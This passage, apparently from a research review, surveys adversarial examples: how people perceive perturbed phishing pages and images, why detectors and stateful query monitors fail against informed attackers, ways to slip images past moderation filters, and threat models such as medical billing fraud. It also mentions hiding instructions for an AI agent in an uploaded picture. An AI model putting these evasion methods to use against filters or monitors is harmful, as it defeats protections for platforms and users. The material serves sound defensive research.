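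The odds come from a statistical model that also accounts for differences between participants and for how well they knew each brand. The 51% rate is better than guessing, because participants called only 14% of the legitimate pages phishing.

The new background altered far more pixels than any typo would, yet it made the page no more suspicious. Only three of 89 comments on these pages mentioned it. Many participants identified the page as phishing but gave unrelated reasons, such as too many brand names at the top. Typos are a well-known sign of a scam, even though any norm would measure them as a smaller change than the background.

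The study can't rule out a small difference, though. Its estimate for the new background is consistent with people identifying between about 42% and 56% of such pages, compared with 51% of ordinary ones. So the background might help or hurt the phisher slightly, but its effect can't be nearly as large as that of typos.

People identified 57% of the pages as phishing when the new background clashed with the boxes in front of it, and 46% when it blended in. The row of images was easier to miss on long pages, where it was far from the top. People identified 27% of the long pages as phishing, compared with 58% of the short ones.

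Participants who said they visited a brand's site at least sometimes were slightly worse at judging pages in its name than people who rarely or never did, with 16% lower odds of judging correctly. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence. One participant who had just checked a Wells Fargo account was sure that a fake Wells Fargo page was genuine. Regular visitors can compare a page only with their memory of the original, which is very different from having both pages side by side.

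Even typos could be worthwhile for the phisher. The detector lets through about 2% of ordinary phishing pages, and people miss about half of those, so roughly one page in a hundred gets past the detector and also fools a person. A page with typos that has already passed the detector fools 15% of viewers. The study included only pages that passed, so this comparison overstates the advantage of the altered pages, but it shows why a phisher might accept a change that makes most people suspicious.

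Yuan and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study was about phishing, so they regard their detection rates as an upper limit. People who come across a phishing page while trying to pay a bill would probably notice less. But the screenshots left out the web address, which gives some fakes away. If the warning makes people more alert to all the changes, it affects comparisons between them less than it affects the overall rates. It could still exaggerate the effect of typos if people who have just read about phishing check the spelling first.

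### Changes that sway people's choices

A change can also affect people without making them suspicious. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once. They first added a step to each network that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 brightness steps, enough for people to see. Each of 38 participants then saw pictures for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering patterns that cut short any further processing, and had to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

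People make mistakes under these conditions anyway, and noise of any kind might cause more. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues therefore turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the answers of networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the properly aligned version, by between 4 and 9 percentage points. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.66. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.)

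In a further test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels for an altered image. For example, they might have to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog after researchers had altered the image so that a network would classify it as a dog. Participants chose the network's answer more often than chance, so the change was doing more than making the picture harder to recognise.

People generally recognised the original objects when given enough time. But in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) repeated the cat-and-dog test with no time limit and still found error rates of 13.5% with the aligned change and 8.9% with the flipped one. They point out that such large changes may have covered important parts of the animals, which would explain some of the original effect.

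Their main experiments used budgets of only 2 to 16 brightness steps and let people take as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of one photograph and said which looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but the researchers had altered one version to push a network towards "cat" and the other to push it towards "truck". People tended to pick the first version when asked which looked more like a cat, and the second when asked which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the clearer or less noisy picture can't explain this, because the pictures were the same for both questions.

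The effect was consistent but small. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants followed the network's answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At a budget of two brightness steps, the effect sizes were 0.18 to 0.20. In the experiment with two questions, people followed the change on 52% of trials at that budget, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to design the changes.

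Psychologists had already debated whether people see any of what networks see in adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess which label a machine would give to strange patterns and altered photographs. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for these factors, agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance. This criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues, whose participants compared two nearly identical versions of one picture and so could infer little from its colours or subject.

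An effect of this size hardly matters to someone trying to hide an attack. Even at 16 brightness steps, people who were shown a single altered picture and asked to name the object made few mistakes. Veerabadran and colleagues are more worried about large audiences, where a change too weak to affect any one viewer reliably could still shift the average judgment. They mention that a politician's photograph might be made to look more trustworthy, but they tested only pictures of objects and animals.

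## How software detects altered inputs and suspicious queries

Software and people can each catch changes that the other misses. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested four attacks against both. Each attack altered photographs of cats until an image classifier labelled them as dogs, using only the scores that the classifier returned. The attacks were the Square Attack; SimBA, which changes individual pixel values; SimBA-DCT, which changes wave patterns that run across the whole image; and ECLIPSE, the researchers' own attack, which makes smoother changes.

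### People and software rank attacks differently

For the software test, Panebianco and colleagues trained a detector for each attack to distinguish altered images from originals by their frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shifts between light and dark down to fine grain, and a formula called the discrete cosine transform gives the strength of each pattern. The detector uses these strengths to classify images. They report its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it rates a random altered image as more likely to be altered than a random original. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

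They also saved the altered images as JPEGs, the usual format for photographs online. JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly notice, which can include the attacker's changes. Finally, 127 people rated images from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered).

| Attack | Images that lost less than 0.05 of the "dog" score after compression | Detector's AUC | Ratings of 0 or 1 from people |
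| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECLIPSE | 19% | 0.50 | 63% |
| SimBA | 2% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Square Attack | 15% | 0.96 | 9% |

SimBA-DCT was the hardest attack for people to see but the second easiest for the detector, which caught 47% of its images without a false alarm. Most people could see SimBA's changes, but the detector did only a little better than guessing on them. The Square Attack was easy for both people and the detector to spot.

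People saw changes of up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, while the software tests allowed up to 0.1. Smaller changes would probably have been harder for the detector to catch, and larger ones easier for people to notice, so the order within each column is more reliable than any comparison between columns. Each detector had also trained on the attack it was meant to catch, an advantage that real defenders often lack. The 0.50 for ECLIPSE comes from a single type of detector, which the attack's designers chose.

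Two of the paper's other figures are easy to misread. The 89% success rate its conclusion gives for ECLIPSE on compressed images is the share that lost less than 0.3 of the "dog" score, and a loss of that size could be enough to change the label. The detector was 87% accurate against ECLIPSE but caught only about 1% of the altered images. Its accuracy was high because it called nearly every image an original, and most of them were.

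### Sounds made for human ears

An attacker who tries only to hide a change from people may put it where software can detect it. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) examines systems that identify speakers by voice, which some banks use to check who is calling. Many of these systems turn the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and then pass it to a neural network.

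People are less sensitive to high frequencies, so one earlier attack confined its changes to the band between 7 and 8 kHz. But recording equipment normally removes most of the sound in that band from genuine recordings, so a defender can treat sound there as suspicious or filter it out. Travers and colleagues tested filters on 150 recordings. After 1,000 rounds of the attack, the system's accuracy was 31.3% without a filter, 79.3% with a filter that cut everything above 7 kHz, and 92% with one that cut everything above 6.5 kHz.

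Other attacks alter the spectrogram directly. In one of the systems Travers and colleagues tested, the two halves of each genuine spectrogram mirror each other, and these attacks broke the symmetry. A single line of code was enough to detect the attacks. An attacker who knows about the check can get past it, but this requires a larger change and more computation.

Travers and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need an imperceptible change. The recording only has to be plausible, meaning a trained listener would believe it came from an ordinary source such as a noisy phone line. (This report uses "unsuspicious" in a similar sense.) They call an attack "surreptitious" if it gets past both the listeners and the software checks.

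Their own attack limits changes to both the spectrogram and the sound. Compared with a standard attack that also reduced accuracy to 40%, it changed the spectrogram half as much and the sound 25% more. After a little training, 119 listeners rated the altered recordings "normal" almost as often as clean, genuine ones, with a gap of less than 5 percentage points. It helped that the researchers had chosen to alter recordings with little background noise. The attack needs access to the system's internal steps. When the researchers had to work from a substitute system instead, the change to the spectrogram was about ten times as large as the standard attack's.

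### Detectors that examine one input at a time

Frequency detectors use statistics of the input itself. Some other detectors examine the activity inside the model, on the theory that a cat photo altered to be labeled "dog" produces activity that is unusual for a dog photo. Others run the model more than once and compare the answers, for example before and after blurring the image. Blurring may stop a small adversarial change from working, but an ordinary photo of a cat should still be labeled "cat".

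Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial examples from seven papers. Six worked less well than their designers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, all ten failed. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made a real difference only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

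An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can use its gradients to guide the search, along with the classifier's. Carlini and Wagner found this type of detector the least effective.

One detector used pixel statistics and worked well on handwritten digits because the borders of genuine digit images are almost always pure black, while attacks tended to leave faint grey there. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border, the statistics of altered and unaltered images showed no detectable difference.

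Another detector used a second network to examine the classifier's internal activity. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of unaltered images, even though the attacker made no attempt to evade it. The informed attacker evaded it with changes 34% larger, which were still too small to see. A third detector measured how typical an image's internal activity was for its label. On CIFAR-10, the altered image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. Similarly, in the iCub robot test, images with larger perturbations had ended up among images of the wrong object.

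Blurring removed 80% of the weaker adversarial examples when the attacker didn't expect it. But a blur is only one more step in the model's calculation, and an attacker who included it in the search needed no larger change than before. The best of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network, ran it about 30 times and checked whether the answers agreed. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know needed changes about five times as large as usual, though these were still invisible.

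Such detectors may still be useful, since many attackers don't know which detector they face. Carlini and Wagner ask designers to test against an attacker who does know, and to report how many altered images a detector catches when it flags only 1% of unaltered ones. Accuracy alone is too easy to misread, as the 87% figure against ECLIPSE shows.

### Why strong detection claims are hard to believe

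Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing something is wrong with an input is not much easier than working out what the input originally showed.

A detector can be treated as a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

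Suppose the classifier receives an image x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x. It first runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector gives a label, uses that label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that one. The search can't come back empty, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. And whatever image x′ the search finds, its distance from the original satisfies

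d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust up to ε, so if it accepts x′ it must give the correct label.

Error-correcting codes can likewise detect more errors than they can correct. If a sender writes every bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but correct only one. A receiver who gets 011 knows that something went wrong, but can recover the message only by assuming a single flip, since 011 could be 111 with one error or 000 with two.

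The classifier in the proof is impractical because nobody can search every image within ε/2, but the proof can be used to check other people's results. Tramèr worked out what the results of 14 published detectors implied about classification. Twelve implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed at the time, though none of the detectors' designers had claimed such a breakthrough. For instance, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

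The theorem doesn't show that the claims are false, because the implied classifier needs an enormous amount of computing, and perhaps robust classification is easy with that much. Tramèr doubts it, because what is lacking seems to be data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but accuracy is lower on new ones. A simpler explanation for the high figures is that most designers tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks. Other researchers later broke a number of these detectors. One digit detector was claimed to withstand changes of up to 8.9 in the ℓ2 norm, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. No detector can do that, since an attacker could replace a 3 with a genuine 8.

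The argument also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector for ε that rejects any input with a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. Results that researchers have proved mathematically, which weak attacks can't inflate, fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best proven detector had 37% at 8/255. Being allowed to reject inputs seems to buy the defender about a doubling of the budget and little more. (The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch, its area, does not, so patch attacks fall outside it.)

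### Looking for the search instead of the result

An attack that can't be detected in the finished image may still be detectable from the queries in the server's logs. ECLIPSE, which people often missed and the frequency detector couldn't find at all, needed a median of 8,125 queries per image.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a system that looks for these queries. (This is a different Chen from the designer of HopSkipJump.) The system keeps a record of each account's recent images. A neural network, trained to give similar images similar lists, turns each image into a short list of numbers. When a new image arrives, the system finds the 50 most similar ones in the record and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the system flags an attack and cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set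 the threshold to flag only 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images arriving in random order.

They ran two label-only attacks against it, and both succeeded every time. But the Boundary Attack used an average of 14,720 queries per image and set off 288 detections, while NES used 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, which is about as early as the system could detect them, because it needs 50 earlier images for its comparison and clears the record after each detection. An attacker would have had to open hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture. Even when the queries were disguised, for example by rotating or brightening the images, NES still set off at least 100 detections on average.

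Monitoring queries cannot stop an attacker who designs the change on a substitute model and sends only the finished image. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their system with a separate defence against such transfer attacks. If the attacker builds the substitute by querying the target, monitoring may detect those queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) mentions similar monitoring systems for this copying, which can also involve many near-identical queries.

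Accounts can be cheap, though, and an attacker can spread queries across many of them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with those of all users. It rounds the pixel values and converts many short stretches of pixels into hashes, codes that can't be turned back into the pixels. A selection of these hashes serves as the image's fingerprint. After a small change to the image, many stretches still round to the same values, so much of the fingerprint stays the same. Blacklight refuses to answer a query that matches an earlier one, whichever account sent it, so opening another account doesn't help the attacker. In tests, it detected most attacks within two to six queries, and the attacks' success rate fell to zero.

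*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four defences, including Blacklight and Chen and colleagues' system. It pointed out that attackers can learn from every refusal something about what the defence counts as similar. Attacks that used this information raised their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several sets of images, with a practical number of queries. Variations on the defences didn't help much. The earlier, better results came from tests against attackers who disguised their queries but didn't learn from the refusals. Like the tests of the ten input detectors, they measured the defence against a weaker opponent than it would eventually face.

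Defenders could respond by flagging queries that are less alike, but they would then flag more innocent ones. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), harmless queries sometimes resemble each other too, so comparing each query with one earlier query at a time produces false alarms. A security camera, for example, may send thousands of nearly identical frames.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to separate the camera from the attacker by looking at the model's scores over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so the scores follow a pattern, whereas the camera's queries don't depend on the answers. Their system first groups similar queries, using a fairly loose threshold and secret random choices. It then checks the scores within each group for signs that later queries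 depended on earlier ones.

In their tests, the system identified up to 100% of attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. The figures for the best earlier system were 97% and 42%. The new system also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack, which is encouraging. But that attack dates from 2023 and targets similarity checks, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would stop someone who also tries to disguise the pattern in the scores. A false-alarm rate of 6% is also high for a busy service, where nearly all sequences are harmless.

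### What a flagged query costs the attacker

Some queries give an attacker away without any record of earlier ones. Someone trying to get a pornographic picture past a website's filter has to send versions of it, and whenever the filter recognises one, the website has a reason to act against the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

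where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the model puts in the forbidden category, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Most earlier work had counted only Q_total.

A flagged query probably costs an attacker far more than an ordinary one. Under Meta's published rules in 2023, an account could not post for a day after seven violations or for 30 days after ten, yet a user could put 1,000 photographs in one album. From figures like these, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. This is an educated guess, because platforms say little about how their filters work.

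They then modified several attacks to use fewer flagged queries but more ordinary ones. They tried one modified attack, a variant of the label-only attack RayS, on a commercial filter for sexual images. The table gives the number of queries needed for a typical image with a budget of 32/255. The last two columns assume that an attacker abandons each account after seven flags, and that a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

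| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 | 172,225 |
| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 | 79,311 |

The modified attack requires 38% more from the attacker than the original by the old measure, but less than half as much by the new one. People could notice the changes at this budget, but they could still see what the pictures showed, which is all this attacker needs.

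For attacks that limit the ℓ2 norm, the saving is much more doubtful. On ordinary photographs, the most economical modification of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised total queries from 1,752 to more than a million. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the modified attack costs nearly twice as much as the original, but at 10,000 times it costs about a quarter less. So whether the modified attack is worth using depends on where the true ratio lies in Debenedetti and colleagues' estimated range.

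Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that defenders also report how many flagged queries an attacker needs to succeed. They leave systems such as Blacklight out of their calculation because they consider banning users for flagged content a more basic precaution. If a service records queries, the attacker must choose between risking more flagged queries and risking detection of similar ones, because the modified attacks avoid flagged queries by sending many more queries that closely resemble each other.

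## Which attackers need their changes to go unnoticed

Papers that propose defences often start by arguing that people stop attacks they recognise, so the dangerous attacks are the ones they can't see. Small changes are hard to see, so the papers conclude that a defence should make the model withstand them. Gilmer and colleagues list well over fifty papers in which the defender faces an attacker who gets a randomly chosen input and may change it by at most ε in some norm.

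The argument that attackers need to hide their changes can fail at every step. There may be nobody watching, or the people watching may have no way to stop the attack. People can see some changes, such as new backgrounds on phishing pages, without becoming suspicious. Mathematical norms, which measure the size of a change, are a poor guide to whether people notice it. An attacker who could hide a change may also prefer a visible one because it is easier to make and works just as well.

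### Easier ways to do the same thing

The usual example is a stop sign that someone has subtly altered so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. (The comparison isn't perfect. A fallen sign affects human drivers too, and somebody will probably report it. An attacker who wants only the self-driving cars to fail needs a sign that people can still read, but it can have stickers or scratches on it.)

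Malware authors have even less reason to make small changes, because nobody checks whether a program's bytes look odd. The program only has to run and do its damage. Some defence papers limit how many of a file's features the attacker may change, but malware authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it, which changes far more than those limits allow.

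In two other examples, an invisible change would work against the attacker. If a driver alters a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it but people don't, anyone who reviews the photograph will read the plate correctly. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs stops both the camera and the reviewer from reading it. If someone alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger sum but people don't, a bank teller who looks at the image will see the original sum and reverse the payment, whereas a traditional forgery might fool the teller as well.

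With face recognition, whether a disguise has to go unnoticed depends on whether there is a guard and what the guard checks. Without a guard, the attacker can wear anything. An ordinary-looking disguise is enough to get past a guard who doesn't know who is banned. If the system admits only people on a list, the guard can compare each visitor with the picture the system matched. The attacker then has to look like that person to both the guard and the camera, so a good prosthetic mask is more useful than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

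An attacker who can choose the input may not need to change anything. They can send ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". A defence against small changes can make this attack easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained to resist small changes misclassified 12.7% of unaltered photographs, so the attack would take about eight attempts on average. Against an ordinary network with 95.3% accuracy, it would take about 21.

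Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his colleagues about how much this matters. He argued that a count of ordinary errors doesn't measure security, because an attacker can find some errors much more easily than others, and can repeat them or use them against many models. He wanted developers to estimate how often they will face an attacker. In one comparison, a hardened model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the kind of attack it was hardened against.

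### Reasons to hide a change anyway

Gilmer and colleagues accept that many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. They don't think the change has to be hidden, since an attacker who can't hide it can still try a visible one. A defence that stops only hidden changes would therefore make the attack harder but not prevent it.

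Attackers with a reputation, a licence or customers to lose, such as doctors and publishers, benefit from being able to give an innocent explanation for what they did. A phisher with a disposable web address has little use for one.

How much an attacker gains from extra time before discovery depends on how long the attack would last anyway. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, cite a finding that the median phishing campaign lasts less than 21 hours and that 95% end within 72 hours. Such a campaign gains little from a change that takes weeks to discover, but a billing fraud that runs for years could gain much more.

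An attacker may also want to use one change thousands of times. Once somebody notices it, the defender can collect examples and train a model to recognise them, so hiding the change helps the attacker keep using it. However, a pattern that people can't see may be easy for software to match if it is the same every time.

Finally, some attacks need an innocent person to look at the input or pass it on. For example, an attacker may hide instructions for an AI agent in a picture and rely on a user to upload it. The picture has to look ordinary to that user, who has probably never seen the original.

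### Advertisements that get past ad blockers

In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) describe online advertising as a perfect example of the narrow threat model. Most ad blockers recognise advertisements by their web addresses or by the page's code, which publishers keep changing to evade them. Perceptual ad blockers analyse the page's visible content instead. An advertising company that wants to get past one has a particular advertisement to show, so it can't keep trying different pictures until one works. It also wants the page to look normal. The blocker runs on the user's computer, so the company can download a copy and calculate its gradients.

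Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual classifiers that they took from ad blockers or modelled on them. The table shows results for four of these, with two different attackers for the last.

| What the classifier looks for | Unaltered cases missed | Change | Attack's success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large advertisements in a frame (Percival) | 3 of 33 | ℓ∞ of 2/255 | 100% |
| Advertisements in a frame (ResNet) | 21 of 39 | ℓ∞ of 2/255 | 100% |
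| The AdChoices logo, which marks advertisements | 5 of 29 | ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 100% |
| Advertisements in a screenshot of the page | 6 of 30 | Publisher lays a 99% transparent mask over the page | 100% |
| Advertisements in a screenshot of the page | 6 of 30 | Advertising network adds one mask to all its advertisements on BBC.com, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 95% |

Tramèr and colleagues calculated a single mask that works on many combinations of pages and advertisements, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a new one each time. But the ResNet classifier missed more than half of the unaltered advertisements.

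A norm limit would have excluded one of the attacks, even though people wouldn't notice the change it makes. The attack targets an older ad blocker, which shrinks each image and compares a simple code for it with the code for the AdChoices logo. Small changes to the pixels hardly affect this code, but adding up to three empty rows or columns to the logo defeated the blocker every time.

The ad-blocking case fits the rules of the narrow threat model well, but not the usual argument for them. Someone using an ad blocker will notice a successful attack at once, even if the perturbation is invisible, because an ad appears. The company keeps the change small because it cares how its pages look and because the law requires ads to be recognisable, and it might accept a little visible grain if that worked better. Publishers also have an easier method for as long as blockers depend on the page's code.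 In 2018 Facebook was repeatedly rearranging the code behind its "Sponsored" label. Users couldn't see these changes, and making them required no adversarial example.

Tramèr and colleagues also describe an attack in which an ordinary user posts a picture that makes the blocker mistake someone else's post for an advertisement and hide it. This attacker does have a reason to avoid attention, since other users might report a strange picture. But those users have no original to compare it with, so the picture only has to avoid looking suspicious.

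### Altered medical images

An attacker committing fraud has a stronger reason to hide the changes, because an auditor may examine the evidence years later. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the diagnosis from a photograph. US dermatologists usually earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary ones. A dishonest dermatologist could alter the photographs so that the model always confirms the diagnosis.

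Sending a photograph of another patient's melanoma would be simpler but riskier. Skin photographs, X-rays and pictures of the retina are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so the insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones and with everything else the doctor has submitted. A small perturbation to the patient's own image reduces this risk because it leaves the identifying features in place.

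Finlayson and colleagues built three diagnostic models and attacked each with small changes (ε = 0.02) and with a conspicuous patch. When they had full access to the model, both attacks reduced accuracy to below 1%. The table shows the results when they designed the attacks on a separately trained copy.

| Accuracy | Diabetic eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
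| Small change | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch taken from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The patch worked better than the small change on two of the three tasks. It also works on any image, so a doctor could attach it to the camera's lens. An attacker therefore needs the small change only when the attack also has to deceive people. Finlayson and colleagues judged the small change imperceptible themselves and didn't test whether other people would notice it.

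Even a perfectly hidden change wouldn't be enough to fool an auditor who knows medicine. A harmless mole still looks harmless after the change, so a diagnosis of melanoma would look wrong. The dishonest doctor described by Finlayson and colleagues avoids this problem by altering only borderline images, on which specialists would disagree anyway. The fraud then depends as much on choosing the right patients as on hiding the change.

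This attacker also has easier options. Some doctors already choose billing codes that pay more than the treatment justifies, which requires no image. The scenario becomes more plausible if insurers let a model decide and check its inputs carefully, because that prevents the easier frauds.

### Small changes as a research problem

Research on small changes can still be useful, even though the security argument for it is weak. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm limit as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. If a change is small enough, the correct label stays the same, so a program can test a model on millions of altered images without anyone having to label them. Gilmer and colleagues know of no comparable way to test a model automatically on all other possible images.

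Starting with small changes also makes sense logically, because an attacker who can make large changes can make small ones too. A model that fails against small changes is therefore not secure against that attacker, but withstanding them is much weaker evidence that the model is secure against larger ones.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the digit classifier that Mądry's group had hardened, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its ℓ∞ budget. They changed only background pixels that weren't near the digit, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a randomly placed line across each image, without knowing the model's weights or training data. For half of the images, the classifier made a mistake within six queries. A person could still read the digits in both cases.

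Gilmer and colleagues say that by 2018 the best solutions to the toy problem optimised the score directly, and their robustness didn't seem to extend to other kinds of attack. They therefore recommend presenting work on this problem as machine-learning research unless it names a real system whose attackers face the same limits. Goodfellow added that studying small changes can still reveal something basic about deep networks that later matters for security.

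### What attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find out what real attackers do. The team, which included researchers from Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined three cases from industry.

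The system that Facebook used to detect spam had four layers, which combined machine learning with other methods. The upper layers blocked attacks that depended on volume, including long series of queries. Deep learning was most useful in the last layer, which few events reached. The system also didn't respond immediately, so an attacker might not know which action had triggered it, or whether a model was involved. Many attacks in the research literature assume a model that answers every query immediately.

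Another was a commercial phishing detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022 it could not classify some 9,000 phishing pages with confidence and passed them to human experts. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues selected 100 of the others that used recognisable tricks, and Yuan and colleagues later took pages from this set for their study of users. Of the 100 pages, 20 had a cropped logo or other image, 13 had no logo, 12 had a different logo and 8 had a patterned background. Others had blurred logos. Anyone could see these changes, and phishers have used such tricks for decades.

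The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past detectors whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about web pages instead of an attack algorithm. The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes because it leaves out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted labour.

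The title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" claims more than the paper's evidence shows, as the team acknowledges: "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" Hidden attacks are the least likely to appear in a database of reported incidents. The phishing sample could also miss gradient-based attacks, because it contains pages that left the detector uncertain. An attacker using gradients would try to push a page well past the detector's threshold. If that worked, the detector would have accepted the page with confidence, and no expert would have seen it.

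Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) found similar tricks in a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They ran seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Phishers had removed logos or login forms, changed a logo's colours, or written "FACEBOOK" in capitals. Some of this may not have been deliberate evasion, since a page could lack a logo through carelessness. Small perturbations also fooled several of the detectors in the researchers' own tests, so phishers' preference for simple tricks doesn't mean that small perturbations would fail.

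More recent papers repeat the claim about gradients without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues to support the statement that no case is known in network intrusion, where attackers usually can't see the detector or query it. People who build machine-learning systems seem to share this view. "Why do so?" was a typical reply when a survey presented in 2022 asked practitioners whether they secured their models.

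### A hypothetical comparison of costs

Suppose a scammer advertises a fake investment on a social network whose software blocks such pictures. Every number in this example is invented. The scammer can crop and recolour each picture by hand, or pay €3,000 for a program that adds a hidden perturbation. Either way, each picture costs €5 to prepare and post. A picture that gets through earns €40 a day until the network removes it. The expected profit from n pictures is

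n(pTv − c) − F

where p is the chance of getting past the software, T the number of days until removal, v the daily income, c the cost per picture and F the one-off cost.

Hiding the perturbation can delay the picture's removal if people would otherwise report it because it looks edited. The picture might then stay up for three days instead of one. Hiding the perturbation gains no time if people report the picture because they recognise the scam.

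| | Visible change | Hidden change, people report the scam | Hidden change, people report the editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of getting past the software | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Days until removal | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One-off cost | €0 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Profit per picture, before the one-off cost | €7 | €19 | €67 |
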